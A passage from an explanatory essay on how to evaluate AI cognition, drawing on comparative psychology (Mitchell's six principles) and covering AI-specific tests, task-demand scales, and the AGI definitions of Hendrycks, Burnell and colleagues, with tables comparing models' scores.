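J. K. Hamlin, the original study's first author, replied in 2015 that small differences in Scarf's scenes may have stopped the babies from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more babies and found no significant preference for either shape, so the preference that researchers had spent seventeen years trying to explain may not have existed.

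In this kind of research, the claim about the babies is what passes or fails. It fails if a rival explanation does better in a condition where the two make different predictions. An evaluator of AI would likewise have to write down the rival explanations of a high score and find a test that separates them. Mitchell gives six principles for doing this:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other creatures. A baby's smile usually means that it is happy, but a similar expression on a monkey's face means terror.
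2. Doubt other people's explanations and your own, and design controls for the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to find out whether the ability carries over to new ones.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers. Many children can count aloud before they understand that the numbers stand for quantities.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse the errors, and value negative results.

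The first principle covers only anthropomorphic bias. The fifth also applies to a model's failures, but a warning about anthropocentric bias should accompany the first.

Mitchell draws on similar proposals by Ivanova, by Voudouris and colleagues, and by Rane and colleagues. Rane and colleagues use transitive inference as their case study. This means working out from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" that A is taller than C. In a common animal version, the experimenter gives food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offers B and D together for the first time. Testing A against E would be useless because A has always brought food and E never has. B and D have each brought food half the time, so a preference for B is harder to explain by rewards alone.

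A written version for a language model needs different precautions. The tester should shuffle the sentences, because if they come in order, the model can pick whichever name appears first. The tester should also invent the names, so that the model cannot have read how tall anyone is.

A comparison is species-fair if each species gets a version of the task that suits its senses, body and motives. Dogs rely heavily on smell, for example, so a fairer equivalent of the mirror test might change a dog's scent instead of its appearance. The versions may differ as long as each one requires the ability in question. Hu and Frank, for instance, compared the probabilities that language models assigned to sentences instead of asking the models about grammar. Because a tester can keep adapting the task until the system passes, each change needs a justification that does not depend on the score it produces.

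Borrowing these methods has one serious drawback: a published control may end up in the next language model's training data, so researchers have to keep inventing new ones. Pfungst could use the same control on a horse every day. The slow pace of the infant dispute is less worrying, because much of that time goes on recruiting babies, whereas a researcher can test a model on thousands of variations in an afternoon. Mitchell thinks the larger obstacle is that AI conferences reject replications as "incremental" and that people dismiss negative results because the next model will be better. Better models have not changed her mind about the method. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she presented the same six principles in a conversation that also covered recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics.

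### Tests designed for AI

Researchers who follow Mitchell's principles still usually start from a human ability, such as analogy, and check whether a model has it. Sühr and colleagues would instead start from how models differ from one another. They do not yet have a finished test, but their position paper sets out the questions that a test's designers would have to answer first.

The evaluator first has to decide what counts as one test-taker. Suppose a model answers yes to a question in 70 out of 100 runs. If the model is an individual, it is one undecided test-taker. If it is a population, 70% of its members say yes, and a researcher might compare it with a town where 70% of the residents do. A third option is to count each character the model plays as a separate test-taker. Sühr and colleagues accept that different choices may suit different purposes, but want researchers to justify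 their choice.

The population of models is also hard to define. Many public models are near-copies of one another, and some are specialized, for instance in writing code, and may form a separate class. Even a representative sample would soon be out of date. Sühr and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators may need methods that stay valid without a defined population of models.

Test designers have to choose traits worth measuring in AI models. These traits may be meaningless for people, and human traits such as anxiety may tell us nothing about a model. One candidate is sensitivity to the order of multiple-choice options. If reordering the options changes a model's answers to 12 out of 100 questions, its score is 12%. This score is useful only if it predicts something else, such as how often the model contradicts itself in longer work.

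Tests designed for AI systems can use procedures that are impossible with people. Researchers can give a model the same question many times without earlier attempts affecting its answers. They can also train every model on the same practice material before the test, so that scores depend less on whether developers had already trained their models for it.

Some AI researchers think alternatives are unnecessary because existing benchmarks work well enough. Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks have driven progress by letting researchers use any method that improves the score. Benchmarks can also rank models reliably. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks in 2019, the models stayed in almost the same order even though their accuracy changed.

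Sühr and colleagues agree that this is valuable but point out that rankings are stable only when all the models have learned from the same data. Competing companies train their models on different data, and people learn from something else entirely. A model that beats people on one test may therefore lose to them on a similar one. A ranking also shows only which model did better, not whether any of them is good enough for a given task.

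The ranking can also depend on arbitrary choices. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A model that gets 90% in chemistry and 60% in law averages 64% across these questions, while one that gets 50% and 70% averages 67%. The second model ranks higher because the collection happens to contain more law questions. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that extra training in law had raised the model's general intelligence.

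A set of traits that apply only to AI could show which models differ and how, but it could not show how a model compares with a person. Many people who use human tests on AI want that comparison. A hospital deciding whether a model can take over some of a pharmacist's work, for example, has to compare the two.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) put tasks and systems on the same scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and "mind modelling", which covers reasoning about other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 (not needed at all) to 5 or more. They suggest that the Sally-Anne task might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

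The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. To check the ratings, five people agreed on levels for a sample of questions, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and fitted a curve to each model's results on each scale, much like the curve psychologists use for right-or-wrong questions. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. For each point on the curve, the researchers used only questions that demanded no more of any other ability than of the one being measured, so that a chemistry question would not count against a model's science score when the model had failed to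 follow a long text.

Psychologists usually estimate a question's difficulty from how other test-takers did on it. Here the difficulty comes from a written description, so a model's measured ability does not depend on which other models took the test. Sühr and colleagues wanted a method like this, which needs no defined population. The result also depends less on the mix of questions. For example, Llama got 62% of the science questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower that score to below 40%, but its measured ability would still be 4.3.

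Zhou and colleagues also rate features, such as volume, that make a question harder without requiring more ability. A model that gets a simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even though ten additions require no more arithmetical ability than one.

Comparing a system's abilities with a task's demands on these scales shows why the system fails. Suppose its levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. It should fail because its second ability is too low. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the method by one of the organisations behind it, applies this to the dispute about whether models reason. The same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second demands much more, so it is more useful to ask how far a model can reason than whether it can.

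Zhou and colleagues checked whether such demand ratings predict a model's results on tasks it has not yet attempted. They trained a simple program on each model's past successes and failures, giving it only the ratings as information about the questions. They compared it with a program that used statistics about the words in each question and with a language model trained on the full text. The scores below give the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability of success to a random question the tested model got right than to a random one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

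| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text of the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word statistics | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings were the most reliable predictor on unfamiliar material, and the program that used them took four seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the language model. An average benchmark score would not help predict which questions a system will answer correctly, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

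The predictions were worse for the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the prediction score for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, and propose a second set of scales for anything rated 5 or above. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so the shortage matters more now. Some abilities also have few questions. Reasoning models did better than others at the higher levels of mind modelling, but only about 300 questions test this, and the researchers advise caution.

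Several of the 18 ratings rise and fall together, and six of them predicted success almost as well as the full set, so good predictions do not show that their names are the right ones. A "logical reasoning" rating of 4, for example, does not show that the researchers have isolated such an ability inside the model.

A deeper problem is that the ratings describe what a task demands of a person. Someone who has never heard of Sally has to think about what she saw, but a model that has memorized the story can skip that step. The method has a scale for how unusual a question is, which should catch some of these cases. It is less likely to catch the opposite error, in which a task looks easy to the rater but includes a step that is hard for models, such as counting places in a reordered alphabet. The scales predict as well as they do because tasks that are hard for people are often hard for models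 too. Where difficulty differs between people and models, the method again applies a human standard that no one has defended.

### Spelling out the human standard

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) openly adopt the human standard, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They break this down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. They take ten broad abilities from it, adapt human tests of each, and give each ability 10 points out of 100.

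| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Under this definition, a system that scores below 100 is not AGI. Both models are now old, so their totals are a poor guide to current systems, but the profile still illustrates the method well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the method with fixing the list of abilities in advance, so that a system cannot pass by doing very well on a favourable selection of them.

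The points depend heavily on judgement. Theory of mind, which counts as part of reasoning, is worth two points, and drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable and that different graders may arrive at different totals. In one sample question on theory of mind, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket, and the AI must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 2 for theory of mind, although it had solved 75% of Kosinski's false-belief tasks.

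They also warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to the way abilities depend on one another by replacing the simple average with a range of averages,

M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where each x is the score on one ability as a fraction of 1. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = 0.5 it gets 49%. As p approaches 0 its score falls to zero, because it got nothing for storing memories. No value of p is simply correct. The choice depends on how much damage one missing ability does, and that varies with the job.

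*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's framework, which also has ten categories, including reasoning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. An evaluator would give the same wide range of unpublished tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each category. An outside body would check the tasks and the results.

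The framework has no results for real systems yet, only three invented profiles. Good tests are missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to create some.

Burnell and colleagues count a score below the human median in any of ten categories as a significant weakness. By that rule, most people have at least one. If the scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten categories. People who score well in one category tend to score well in others, so the true share is higher, but even if every pair of scores correlated at 0.5, it would be only about one in eleven (assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution). A system that falls below the median in some category may therefore have a more even profile than the typical person. The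 rule can still help a company that wants to know about every weakness, but it does not separate systems that have human-level intelligence from those that lack it.

The two frameworks differ on what counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues think a model creates an illusion of generality when it relies on workarounds, such as a very long input in place of long-term memory or a search tool in place of accurate recall. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and users never use the model without them. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The choice of what to include can change a score from 63% to nearly 100%, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a similar gap in Hendrycks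 and colleagues' definition, which does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

Burnell and colleagues also want people and systems to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Matching conditions are easy to check, but they can conflict with a species-fair comparison because identical rules may burden one side more than the other, for example when both have to answer immediately.

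The main argument against this approach is that a list of human abilities may be wrong for a machine. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they think these reveal little about AI systems, while Hendrycks and colleagues give them a fifth of the points. Burnell and colleagues themselves expect that some parts of human cognition will be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack, which their profile does not measure. Researchers also have to check that the adapted tests work the same way for models as for people, which is again the problem of measurement invariance.

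### Whether a new test can keep the old words

People learned what "belief" and "reasoning" mean from talking about one another. Researchers who drop the comparison with people, or rate tasks on a new scale, therefore have to justify using these words for what they measure. Sühr and colleagues give the example of defining machine intelligence as the amount of computation used to train a model. This definition would be precise and easy to apply, but anyone who heard that a model was intelligent would take it to mean something else. They conclude that a test of a trait with a clear human counterpart needs strong links to the signs of that trait in people.

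A defender of new tests can reply that scientists have often changed what a word means and been right to keep the word. People once judged temperature by touch. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Physicists could still call this reading temperature because thermometer readings mostly match what people feel as hot and cold, and because physicists could explain the exceptions. Metal, for example, feels colder because it draws heat out of the hand faster. Chemists did much the same with "acid", which once meant something sour and now includes liquids that are unsafe to taste.

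A new test could justifiably be called a test of reasoning if it agreed with ordinary judgement in clear cases and explained the cases where it differed. The demand scales partly meet this standard, since people and GPT-4o largely agree about the levels and the levels predict success. But the scales do not yet explain why a model fails a puzzle that is rated as easy. A measure of sensitivity to the order of options does not have to meet the standard, because it can be described without an everyday word such as "reasoning". Tests of belief are less developed. The proposals test whether a system can follow what other people believe, but none offers a way to find out whether the system believes anything itself.

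The comparison with temperature has a limit. Knowing a spoon's temperature gives people few other expectations about it, but when they hear that a system reasons well, they expect it to have other traits that good reasoners usually have. For Freiesleben, who would start from the human network of abilities, changing what "reasoning" means for models means changing which other abilities we may expect alongside it. If models often combine strong reasoning with poor working memory, researchers can still say that they reason, but should add that good reasoning is no longer a safe basis for inferring good memory.
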